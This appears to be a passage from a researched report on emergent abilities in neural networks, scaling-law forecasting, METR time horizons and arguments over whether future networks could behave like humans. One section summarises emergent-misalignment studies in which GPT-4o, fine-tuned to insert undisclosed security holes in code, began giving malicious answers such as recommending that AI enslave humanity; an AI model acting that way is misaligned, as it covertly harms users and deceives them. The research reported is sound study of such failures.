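Graphs like these usually show one trained network at each size, but a different random start might have given a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random choices, such as the starting parameters.

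At many sizes, the networks fell into two distinct groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

If 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of networks succeed at five increasing sizes, the average over many networks rises in a straight line. But a researcher who trains only one network at each size might well get two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability emerges at the third size. By chance, another researcher doing the same could place the threshold elsewhere or find no clear threshold. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one set of random choices gave a sharp jump and another gave a nearly straight line, even though the training data and settings were the same.

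Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the two groups. The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

The experimenters found one abrupt change that didn't depend on luck. Single-layer networks were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer ones, however wide the networks were. When the experimenters held the width fixed and added layers, successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers. So there was a minimum size for success, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. A failed run at a given size is therefore weak evidence that networks of that size can't learn the task.

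Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the text, the model with half a billion parameters scored either near zero or about 25 per cent and above. The model with 1.5 billion parameters always scored roughly 25 per cent or more.

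MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learnt to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. That is a much simpler ability than knowing law or medicine, which suggests that some of the sudden progress on such exams may come from learning how to take them.

### What changes inside the network

Attention is the step in which a language model computes, for each token, how much information to take from each earlier token. Each layer has several "attention heads" that do this in parallel. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it assigns to the tokens of a text.

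Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) linked sudden jumps in ability to sparse attention patterns in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of small language models released with checkpoints (copies saved during training), at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. In one task, the prompt contains a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last token, and the model has to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learnt to do this, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learnt it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between random starts.

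Within a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Two attention heads changed at the same time. Both had been spreading their weights roughly evenly over the text, but now one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the part of the sequence that the model had to copy.

To test whether this was a coincidence, Baherwani and colleagues recorded the attention patterns at the first checkpoint with the ability, picked the 16 heads that made the most difference, and imposed those heads' patterns on the previous checkpoint. With nothing else changed, the earlier model's probability for the correct token rose most of the way to the later model's. They got similar results on three other tasks, including finishing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. So the earlier models already had most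 of what they needed, and lacked the abilities mainly because they didn't attend to the right places.

An artificial problem helps explain why such patterns can appear suddenly. The network is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the old ones, and is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Attending to only two of the right bits doesn't lower the loss, because the third can always reverse the answer. The network's loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever attention heads began attending to the right three bits for another position. When the experimenters pushed the attention towards the correct bits from the start, the long flat periods disappeared.

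This is the best evidence so far that some jumps reflect a real change in the network, because it combines a continuous measure with an intervention on the cause. But the Pythia models tested all have under a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. The interventions also made the abilities appear only one checkpoint earlier, which is at most 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. And each jump is for a single prompt. The jumps came at different times for different prompts on the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

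The same reasoning may explain why overall loss falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues favour a hypothesis from Eric Michaud and co-authors that a language model learns many small skills, each of them abruptly. When thousands of small jumps happen at different times, their sum looks like a smooth curve.

In 2022, Alethea Power and co-authors described a related phenomenon called "grokking" in small networks trained on simple rule-based problems. Such a network first memorises its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. If training continues long after that point, its performance on new examples can become perfect. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish this from the jumps in Pythia, in which the training loss itself drops. In grokking, the training loss has already levelled off, so someone watching only that number would not see the improvement coming. Du and colleagues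 suggest, but did not test, that something related may happen in language models, which could already have fitted certain patterns, such as addition, while still having much to learn from the rest of the text.

### Sudden and unpredictable are different things

The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic was largely an artefact of the scoring, since the same answers gave a smooth curve under another measure. The jumps in the Pythia models and the split between successful and failed networks are real, because they remain under continuous measures. Nobody has examined most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' original list this closely, so it is unclear whether their jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, still calls the suddenness contested.

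Even a real jump can be predictable, however. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. If researchers know how p changes as models grow, they can calculate roughly when perfect ten-token answers will become common, even if the curve is steep. Wei and colleagues conclude from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities "by simply extrapolating" from small models. That is true if the small models all score zero on the measure being extrapolated, but another measure of the same models may already be changing.

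A threshold in loss is harder to use in this way. Once researchers know that an ability begins at a loss of 2.2, they can estimate how large a network they need to reach that loss. But Du and colleagues found the number by training models that crossed it, and they could not have located it from the flat scores before the threshold. Random starts also make prediction harder. Researchers may be able to predict that 70 per cent of networks of a certain size will learn a task, but not whether the next expensive training run will produce one that does.

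Smooth progress doesn't guarantee that we can predict new abilities either. Stanford HAI's article about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond the evidence. A smooth curve can level off unexpectedly, and it helps with prediction only for tasks that somebody has thought to measure. Wei and colleagues think we probably don't know all the tasks that language models can already perform when given a few examples.

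## How far can new abilities be forecast?

Before developers pay for a very large training run, they want to know what they will get. They usually train a series of small networks by the same recipe, measure each one, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size they plan to build. This works best for predicting pretraining loss, less well for scores on a particular test, and not at all for behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

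### The loss of a larger network

A scaling law for loss can be very short. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the loss at the end of training. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the small networks. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and it isn't zero because the way a sentence continues can't always be predicted.

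In an invented example, three small networks trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations reach losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The first tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.40, and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If the formula holds, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.8 times the previous drop, so the next three drops are about 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. A network trained with 10²³ operations, a thousand times more than the largest of the three, should therefore reach a loss of about 2.16. With ever more computation, the loss would approach 1.50, which is c.

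This forecast is quite sensitive to measurement error. If the third network's loss had come out at 2.80 instead of 2.78, the same calculation would give 2.28 for the large network. An error of 0.02 in the measurement would therefore change the forecast by about 0.12. To reduce this sensitivity, developers fit the curve to more than three networks and try to tightly control everything except scale.

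With that care, the method works well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data, using networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using the run's partial results. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate, but it published neither the model's size nor the amount of computation, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. Forecasts for Delphi, a series of openly released language models, are easier to check. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers registered a forecast for the largest model, with 25 billion parameters, and came within 0.2 per cent of its final loss, using 300 times less computation than the run itself.

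Other versions of the formula separate the size of the network from the amount of text. The most widely used, from Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors in 2022, is L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and e, a, b, α and β are fitted constants. If N grows while D stays the same, the last term doesn't shrink, so the shortage of text limits how much a bigger network can improve. Researchers are still revising these formulas, and *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes one called Farseer, which it reports extrapolates better than Hoffmann's. These formulas describe past training runs, so a developer who changes the training recipe may have to fit them again.

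### Scores on a test

A forecast of loss says nothing directly about whether a network will be able to write a working program. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in the language Python. The method was to let each smaller model attempt a problem many times, record the share of attempts that passed, take the logarithm, and average over problems. With the sign reversed, this average fell roughly as a power of the computation used:

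−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. If the left side is 2.3 for a small model, its typical pass rate is about 10 per cent. If more computation cuts that figure to a quarter, the typical pass rate rises to about 56 per cent. So the formula can describe a model that goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, as long as the small model succeeds now and then.

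OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. But the method only works on problems that every one of the smaller models solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't be applied to problems that small models never solve, which is where a new ability would appear.

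The same report describes a trend that reversed. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did well. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

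In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often the relationship between loss and test scores is regular enough to extrapolate. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

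The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, one research group's models improved steadily as loss fell, while another group's models alternately improved and worsened. The two groups had used some of the same training text, but their models differed in design, and one group offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, apparently because its models had losses too similar to reveal one. The choice of text for measuring loss also changed which of two training collections looked better for a reading task.

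Lourie and colleagues' 39 per cent includes only tasks whose scores closely followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation. Some of the other tasks might follow a more complicated curve, so the share of abilities that can be predicted may be higher. The researchers say their finding concerns "current practice", and they compare it with the early days of neural networks, when training was unreliable until people learnt how to do it. But they show that a developer can't assume a clean trend for a new task just because other tasks have one.

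### Better methods in 2026

All three of those critics later helped build a better forecaster. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, which learnt from 144 earlier training runs how accuracy on 66 tasks tends to develop. It predicts accuracy over the last 80 per cent of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20 per cent and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual words of a sample text.

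Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the formula had the advantage of using the true future loss as an input. The forecaster also did well on models of a different design and on 13 tasks excluded from its training. It correctly picked which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the formula.

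Many of these scores don't vary much, so an average error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On BoolQ, the forecaster's average error was 5.3 points, while always guessing the average score from past runs would have given an error of 7.0. The method also needs data from the first fifth of a run before it can predict the rest, so it can't help someone decide whether to start. In all the tasks, the model chooses among given answers, and Hu and colleagues warn that tasks in which it has to write something may behave differently.

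Other researchers have kept the formula and made it more flexible. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), the curve can bend at several places and depend on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training all at once. Of the formulas compared, this one extrapolated best on 89 per cent of the language tasks and 61 per cent of the image tasks, but there were only nine language tasks, and several of the rival formulas were simplified versions of it.

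They also tested where prediction stops, using an artificial puzzle on which a network makes no visible progress for several hundred training steps and then improves. Their formula correctly predicted the later improvement from early data. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaged over infinitely many runs. Even then, the formula could predict the curve beyond a bend only if some of the data came from close enough to that bend. If a curve stays flat for a long way and turns upward far beyond the largest network anyone has trained, measuring the flat part more precisely doesn't reveal the turn.

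One way around this problem is to make the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution with each question, either the first part or the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. A small model that scores zero without help may solve many problems when it can read half the solution, so its score gives some indication of how close it is to solving them unaided.

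In the simplest version of their formula, accuracy depends on the sum β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of the computation used in training, H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted constants. Adding a fixed amount of help therefore has the same effect as multiplying the computation by a fixed factor. Suppose a small model needs 60 per cent of the solution to get half the problems right, a model with ten times the computation needs 40 per cent, and one with a hundred times needs 20 per cent. If the pattern continues, a model with a thousand times the computation will get half of them right with no help, and researchers can forecast this before any model has succeeded unaided.

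Across five combinations of model family and test, the median error fell from 21 percentage points with an ordinary curve to 4.3 with hints. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models of one family predicted that the family's largest model would score almost 100 per cent on a mathematics competition. The true score was 12 per cent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. For the Delphi models, the researchers used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, they predicted its score on school mathematics problems to within 3 points. The true score was 25.9 per cent, and an ordinary curve was 13 points too low.

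van Adrichem and colleagues mostly chose cases in which the small models score near zero and the large ones don't, so the figure of 21 points describes the ordinary method where it is at its weakest. Delphi was the only one of their five families that its developers had built as a series for this purpose. Chance differences between training runs also mattered a great deal. With one run at each size, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points, and with several runs at most sizes it was 3.3. Finally, the method needs a test with a correct worked solution for every problem. Developers have those for school mathematics, but probably not for many of the abilities that would surprise people most.

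Most forecasts of test scores also reach less far than forecasts of loss. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in their smaller experiments. A finished model's score also depends on more than its pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with similar amounts of computation differed widely after further training. It therefore estimates how high the best models are likely to score on a given training budget, which is more useful than a single prediction for each model to someone worried about what skilled people could get a network to do.

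### When an ability will appear

During training, a developer may want to predict when a network will gain a particular ability. The loss is often little help, but the network's internals may show earlier signs.

The best-studied example is the copying ability from the Pythia experiments. A "previous-token head" is an attention head that concentrates on the previous token, and an "induction head" is one that finds what to copy. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes work by Catherine Olsson and co-authors on 34 language models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, when the induction heads formed. The previous-token heads had formed before them.

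Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, turned this order of events into a forecasting rule. He trained 30 small two-layer networks, which differed only in their random choices, on an artificial language. The copying ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. When the previous-token head became strong enough, Howe's rule predicted that copying would follow about 975 steps later.

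The networks triggered the alarm in almost exactly the order in which they learnt to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median warning came about 15 per cent of the training run before copying appeared. A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe also fixed his rule in advance and tried it on 20 new networks with changed settings or a different artificial language. In 19 of them, copying appeared within the predicted 300-step window.

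These numbers look less striking when compared with making the same guess for every network. All 30 original networks learnt to copy at about the same time, so a guess of 6,525 steps would never have been wrong by more than 875. The rule reduced that error a good deal.

Howe tried harder than most researchers do to break his own rule. He designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without copying, and trained ten networks on it that could not learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten. He could fix this by also requiring an early improvement in copying itself. The prediction that copying would appear 975 steps after the alarm also failed when he changed how fast the networks learnt. A proportional rule, in which copying appears at about 1.19 times the number of steps to the alarm, then passed a new test on five networks.

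The work is a single-author preprint on one ability in very small networks. Howe registered his predictions in his own public files, not with a third party. The main obstacle to using the method more widely is that researchers must already know which internal change comes before the ability. They knew this for copying because they had spent years analysing the mechanism. Howe says that most abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that a developer who trains one enormous model has no set of comparable runs on which to check for false alarms.

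### Behaviour that nobody has named

Every method so far starts with a named ability and a way to measure it. To fit a curve, a researcher needs each small network's score on a test of that ability. These methods therefore can't forecast a behaviour that nobody has thought of, even with more computing power or a better formula, because there is no test for it.

Researchers can write thousands of tests for a model, but people will make far more varied requests than any list of tests contains. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Deep Ganguli et al., 2022) argues that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities and outputs that are hard to predict. A new skill that affects one sentence in a million would hardly change the average loss.

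*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and co-authors, gives a good example of an unnamed behaviour. They further trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, on about 6,000 examples of a narrow task. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance by recommending that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time. The broader change did not appear when the users in the training examples explained that they wanted insecure code for a class on computer security.

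*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-authors, reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected. Such a survey is better evidence of surprise than the usual accounts people give afterwards, but it only shows what those experts expected, not that nobody could have predicted the result. In hindsight, it is fairly natural that a model trained to harm users in secret would learn something more general than a programming habit.

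Scaling laws for loss or programming skill would not have suggested this behaviour, because the surprising answers were about other subjects. Once the behaviour had a name and a test, Turner, Soligo and co-authors reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so researchers can now measure how it varies with model size and training data. As with Broad's emergent laws, prediction became possible once people had observed one instance.

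If new models have often done things nobody foresaw, we can reasonably expect the next few to do so as well. But we can't tell from that record what those things will be.

### What people predict

Human forecasters can use judgement, news and knowledge of companies' plans, so they can make predictions without a series of small networks or a curve to extrapolate. But their record on recent AI progress is rather poor.

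In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a forecasting tournament. Its participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school pupils. The median forecast was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. AI reached that standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

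More recent forecasts may have the same fault. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But these errors concern particular tests and don't show that experts are too cautious about everything. Earlier AI forecasters often expected far too much. The institute's panel also gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100, but that forecast can't be checked yet.

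Forecasters can instead extend a trend in what the best available models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human an hour. Because the measure covers many tasks, it doesn't depend on fluctuations in a single test.

The horizon has grown quickly, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 17 hours in a year at the faster rate and to less than 4 at the slower one. Both rates are fitted to METR's own data, and choosing between them requires judging whether the recent acceleration will last.

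The trend is also hardest to check at the longest horizons, where forecasters most need new data. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then it had tested Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. In March, a correction to the statistical method had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not show which tasks of that length a model can do, since a 50 per cent success rate could mean reliable success on some kinds of task and complete failure on others.

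The table sets out these forecasts by what people are trying to predict.

| What people want to predict | What they predict it from | How well it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss of a large training run | Smaller runs with the same recipe | Within 0.2% for Delphi, using 300 times less computation |
| Score on a named test that small models sometimes pass | Smaller models' scores | Accurate for most HumanEval groups in GPT-4; a clean trend on 18 of 46 tasks in the review by Lourie and colleagues |
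| Score on a named test that small models almost always fail | Scores with partial solutions as hints | Median error of 4.3 points, against 21 without hints, according to van Adrichem and colleagues |
| Scores during the rest of a training run | The first 20% of that run | Average error of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, according to Hu and colleagues |
| When a named ability will appear in a run | A known internal precursor | Warning about 15% of the run ahead, for one ability in small networks, according to Howe |
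| Length of tasks that the best models can complete | METR's past measurements | Doubling time of 89 or 196 days, depending on the period; unreliable above 16 hours |
| Date of a named achievement | Expert judgement | Mathematical Olympiad gold came 5 years before the experts' median and 10 before the superforecasters' |
| Behaviour nobody has named | No scores exist to fit | No method; experts did not expect emergent misalignment |

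## Can anyone rule out human-like behaviour in future networks?

Nobody has a method for forecasting behaviour that no one has named, and the cannot-rule-out argument builds on that gap. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Large networks have shown behaviour that their builders did not predict.
2. Nobody has a theory that predicts which behaviours future networks will show.
3. Without such a theory, or a proof of impossibility, nobody can be confident that a given behaviour will not appear.
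4. Nothing we know excludes human-like behaviour in networks.

So nobody can confidently rule out human-like behaviour in future networks.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that we should not be confident if we are ignorant in a certain way. Premises 2 and 4 are claims that we are ignorant in that way, and premise 1 mainly shows that this ignorance has had consequences.

### The surprises and the missing theory

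Few-shot learning in GPT-3 and the malicious answers from the model trained on insecure code are enough to establish Premise 1. But Havlík admits that his phrase "creation without understanding" is an exaggeration, because engineers were deliberately trying to build capable networks. An ability that developers hoped for and got sooner than they expected is a poor precedent for a trait that nobody was trying to produce.

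Premise 2 is mostly true. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that existing theory often can't predict when a network will handle new inputs well, or even specify which inputs are too different from the training data. Theory does better on narrower questions, such as how large each training adjustment should be as networks grow.

*AI and World Models* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. It argues that a theory of a network would have to include billions of connection strengths, so the only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network on the exact inputs in question. Future engineers, or even a superintelligent AI, could do no better, and nobody could ever extrapolate with confidence from tests to real use. This goes too far, because developers can estimate a network's error rate on requests like the ones they have tested, much as people can estimate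 how many random patterns in the Game of Life will produce a glider. They have much less evidence when the requests change, or when the network is far larger than any they have measured. Human-like traits in networks that don't exist yet are among these harder cases, so the argument doesn't need the stronger claim.

### Why we can rule out perpetual motion

Premise 3 seems to prove too much, because the same reasoning would stop an engineer from ruling out perpetual motion. Without seeing the plans, she can confidently say that a machine said to deliver more energy than it takes in doesn't work. She can say the same about every such machine that anyone will ever build, even though she has no list of future machines and no theory of what inventors will think of.

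She can be confident because energy is conserved in every machine, whatever its parts and however it was built, and physicists have tested this on a huge variety of systems. Her confidence rests on a well-tested general law rather than a mathematical proof, so premise 3 needs to allow for both.

Premise 3 also has to allow for ordinary statistics. Nobody can predict next week's lottery draw or prove that a particular ticket will lose, but anyone who knows that there are ten million tickets can be very confident that it will. We can be confident about something unpredictable when we know roughly how the possibilities are distributed, but nobody knows this for the behaviours that future networks might show. The repaired premise would therefore be that confidence requires a theory, a proof, a well-tested law or relevant frequencies. The argument then holds only if sceptics have none of these.

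In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the book that their 2026 article defends, Landgrebe and Smith claim that human-level artificial intelligence is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. They argue that the only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, meaning that its interacting parts keep changing how the whole behaves, and they hold that no such model of a complex system is possible. They expect critics to reply that mathematics may improve. They answer that such a model would take discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that nothing of the kind is on the horizon.

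In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) points out that Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems defeat every known type of mathematical model, but don't prove that no other type could exist, which their conclusion requires. He also denies that general intelligence needs highly accurate prediction. Human drivers predict traffic imperfectly and sometimes crash, so a machine could drive as well as they do without being perfect.

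Landgrebe and Smith's argument also differs from conservation of energy in that it limits one way of building a machine rather than what the machine can do. People who train networks don't write down a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a trained network is itself a model, fitted to past data, and that human life is "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that averages over many cases can mislead about how any one case unfolds. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a repeated bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5 per cent a round, and in the long run almost everyone is ruined. In their view, fitting the training data well therefore doesn't guarantee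 that a network will cope with a world that keeps changing.

That is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but a system without a guarantee may still work. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. If so, brains are physical systems that cope without an accurate mathematical model of their surroundings, whereas nature has no example of a perpetual motion machine. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a separate reason why a machine could not do what brains do.

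### What the brain proves

We know so little that "nothing we know excludes it" is weak support for premise 4. The brain provides more positive support, because it is a physical object that holds conversations, makes jokes and learns new skills. The laws of physics therefore permit such behaviour.

Some people go further and argue that a computer could therefore do the same. As Landgrebe and Smith present their opponents' argument, the brain is a finite physical system that changes over time according to physical laws. According to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer (a quantum computer, in his version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

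Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need a starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one brain along one course and would not predict an open environment. Both men are materialists, and their argument does not appeal to a soul.

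Nobody will build an AI by copying a brain particle by particle, but there may be other routes. Evolution produced brains without measuring particles or solving equations, so human intelligence doesn't require a designer who understands it.

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) doubt that people could build a human-level intelligence by accident. They grant that someone can light a fire without knowing any chemistry, but insist that "one cannot just happen to build a human-level intelligence" and then take it apart to learn how humans work. They don't conclude that machines can never reach that level, and they reject armchair claims that AIs must be conscious or that they can't be. Their doubt about accidental success is reasonable, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and worked on living animals that had to survive, but it is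 a judgement about difficulty and doesn't rule success out. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can produce human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a digital network can, or whether people could find the right one in a useful amount of time.

### What a network could represent

People who think networks can do anything a brain does often cite the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. The theorem concerns the simple one-hidden-layer network from the start of this report, g(x) = C · σ(A·x + b).

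Landgrebe and Smith quote a version in which σ is any continuous function from numbers to numbers that isn't a polynomial. Let f be any continuous function that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers, K any closed and bounded region of inputs, and ε any tolerance greater than zero. Then, with enough hidden units, there are parameters A, b and C such that g(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in K. If σ is a polynomial, this fails for some f.

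For example, let f(x) = x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and let σ turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers unchanged. Each hidden unit can then add one bend to a line, so ten units can produce ten straight segments that join points on the curve, with an error of at most 0.0025. A hundred units can reduce the maximum error to 0.000025, and adding more can make it arbitrarily small.

The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region. If the input is 10, the ten-unit network extends its last straight piece and gives 18.1, when the right answer is 100. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training would find the ten units. For example, if the training data contain only the inputs 0 and 1, which are their own squares, a network that returns its input unchanged gets a perfect score without learning anything about squaring. The theorem sets no limit on the number of hidden units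 either, so the network it guarantees for a complicated function may be too large to build or too slow to run.

A network that turns each date next year into that day's winning lottery numbers exists in the same sense as the one that approximates x², but nobody knows how to train it. So the theorem can't show that a network will learn to behave like a person. It does remove one possible objection, that such networks can't represent the required function, and Landgrebe and Smith concede that representational capacity isn't the obstacle. They question whether human behaviour is a fixed function at all, since a person's reply depends on their mood and on everything that has happened to them. The input could include that history, but this makes the function far harder to learn.

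Trained networks are better evidence. Cognitive scientists used to cite certain human behaviours as signs that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that networks without built-in symbols now produce those behaviours too, although they still differ from people in coherence, truthfulness and the kinds of generalisation they favour. It adds that they do so only after training on data that symbolic systems generated. People can therefore no longer use those behaviours to show that networks are the wrong kind of system for human-like behaviour, though a sceptic may still appeal to other behaviours or to formal limits.

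### The Chinese room and the luminous room

John Searle's 1980 argument, the best-known one against thinking computers, doesn't contradict premise 4 if "behaviour" means what an observer can see. Searle restated the argument in *Scientific American* in 1990, and Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes by the rules and passes out answers that no one can tell from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In his terms, programs are purely formal (syntax), minds have meaningful contents (semantics), and syntax alone is neither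 the same as semantics nor sufficient for it.

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they say Searle isn't entitled to his general principle about syntax because it assumes nearly everything he wants to prove. They imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell in the 1860s, when Maxwell had just suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and declares that forces alone can never amount to light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. They think Searle makes the same mistake of treating what he can't imagine as impossible.

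Searle answers that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, whereas 0s and 1s, considered as symbols, have none beyond determining the next step of the program. He could decide that the symbols he is shuffling stand for chess moves, while someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions, and nothing in the symbols would make one reading correct.

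Searle makes a strong case against "strong AI", the view that anything running the right program must have a mind, even if it is made of beer cans and windmills. But he explicitly distinguishes this from the view that computers might, for all we know, be thinking. He concedes that logic does not rule out a computer's hardware giving off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he considers the idea scientifically "out of the question". He also regards it as "up for grabs" whether people could create artificial thinking systems. So the Chinese room is not meant to refute someone who says only "we can't rule it out".

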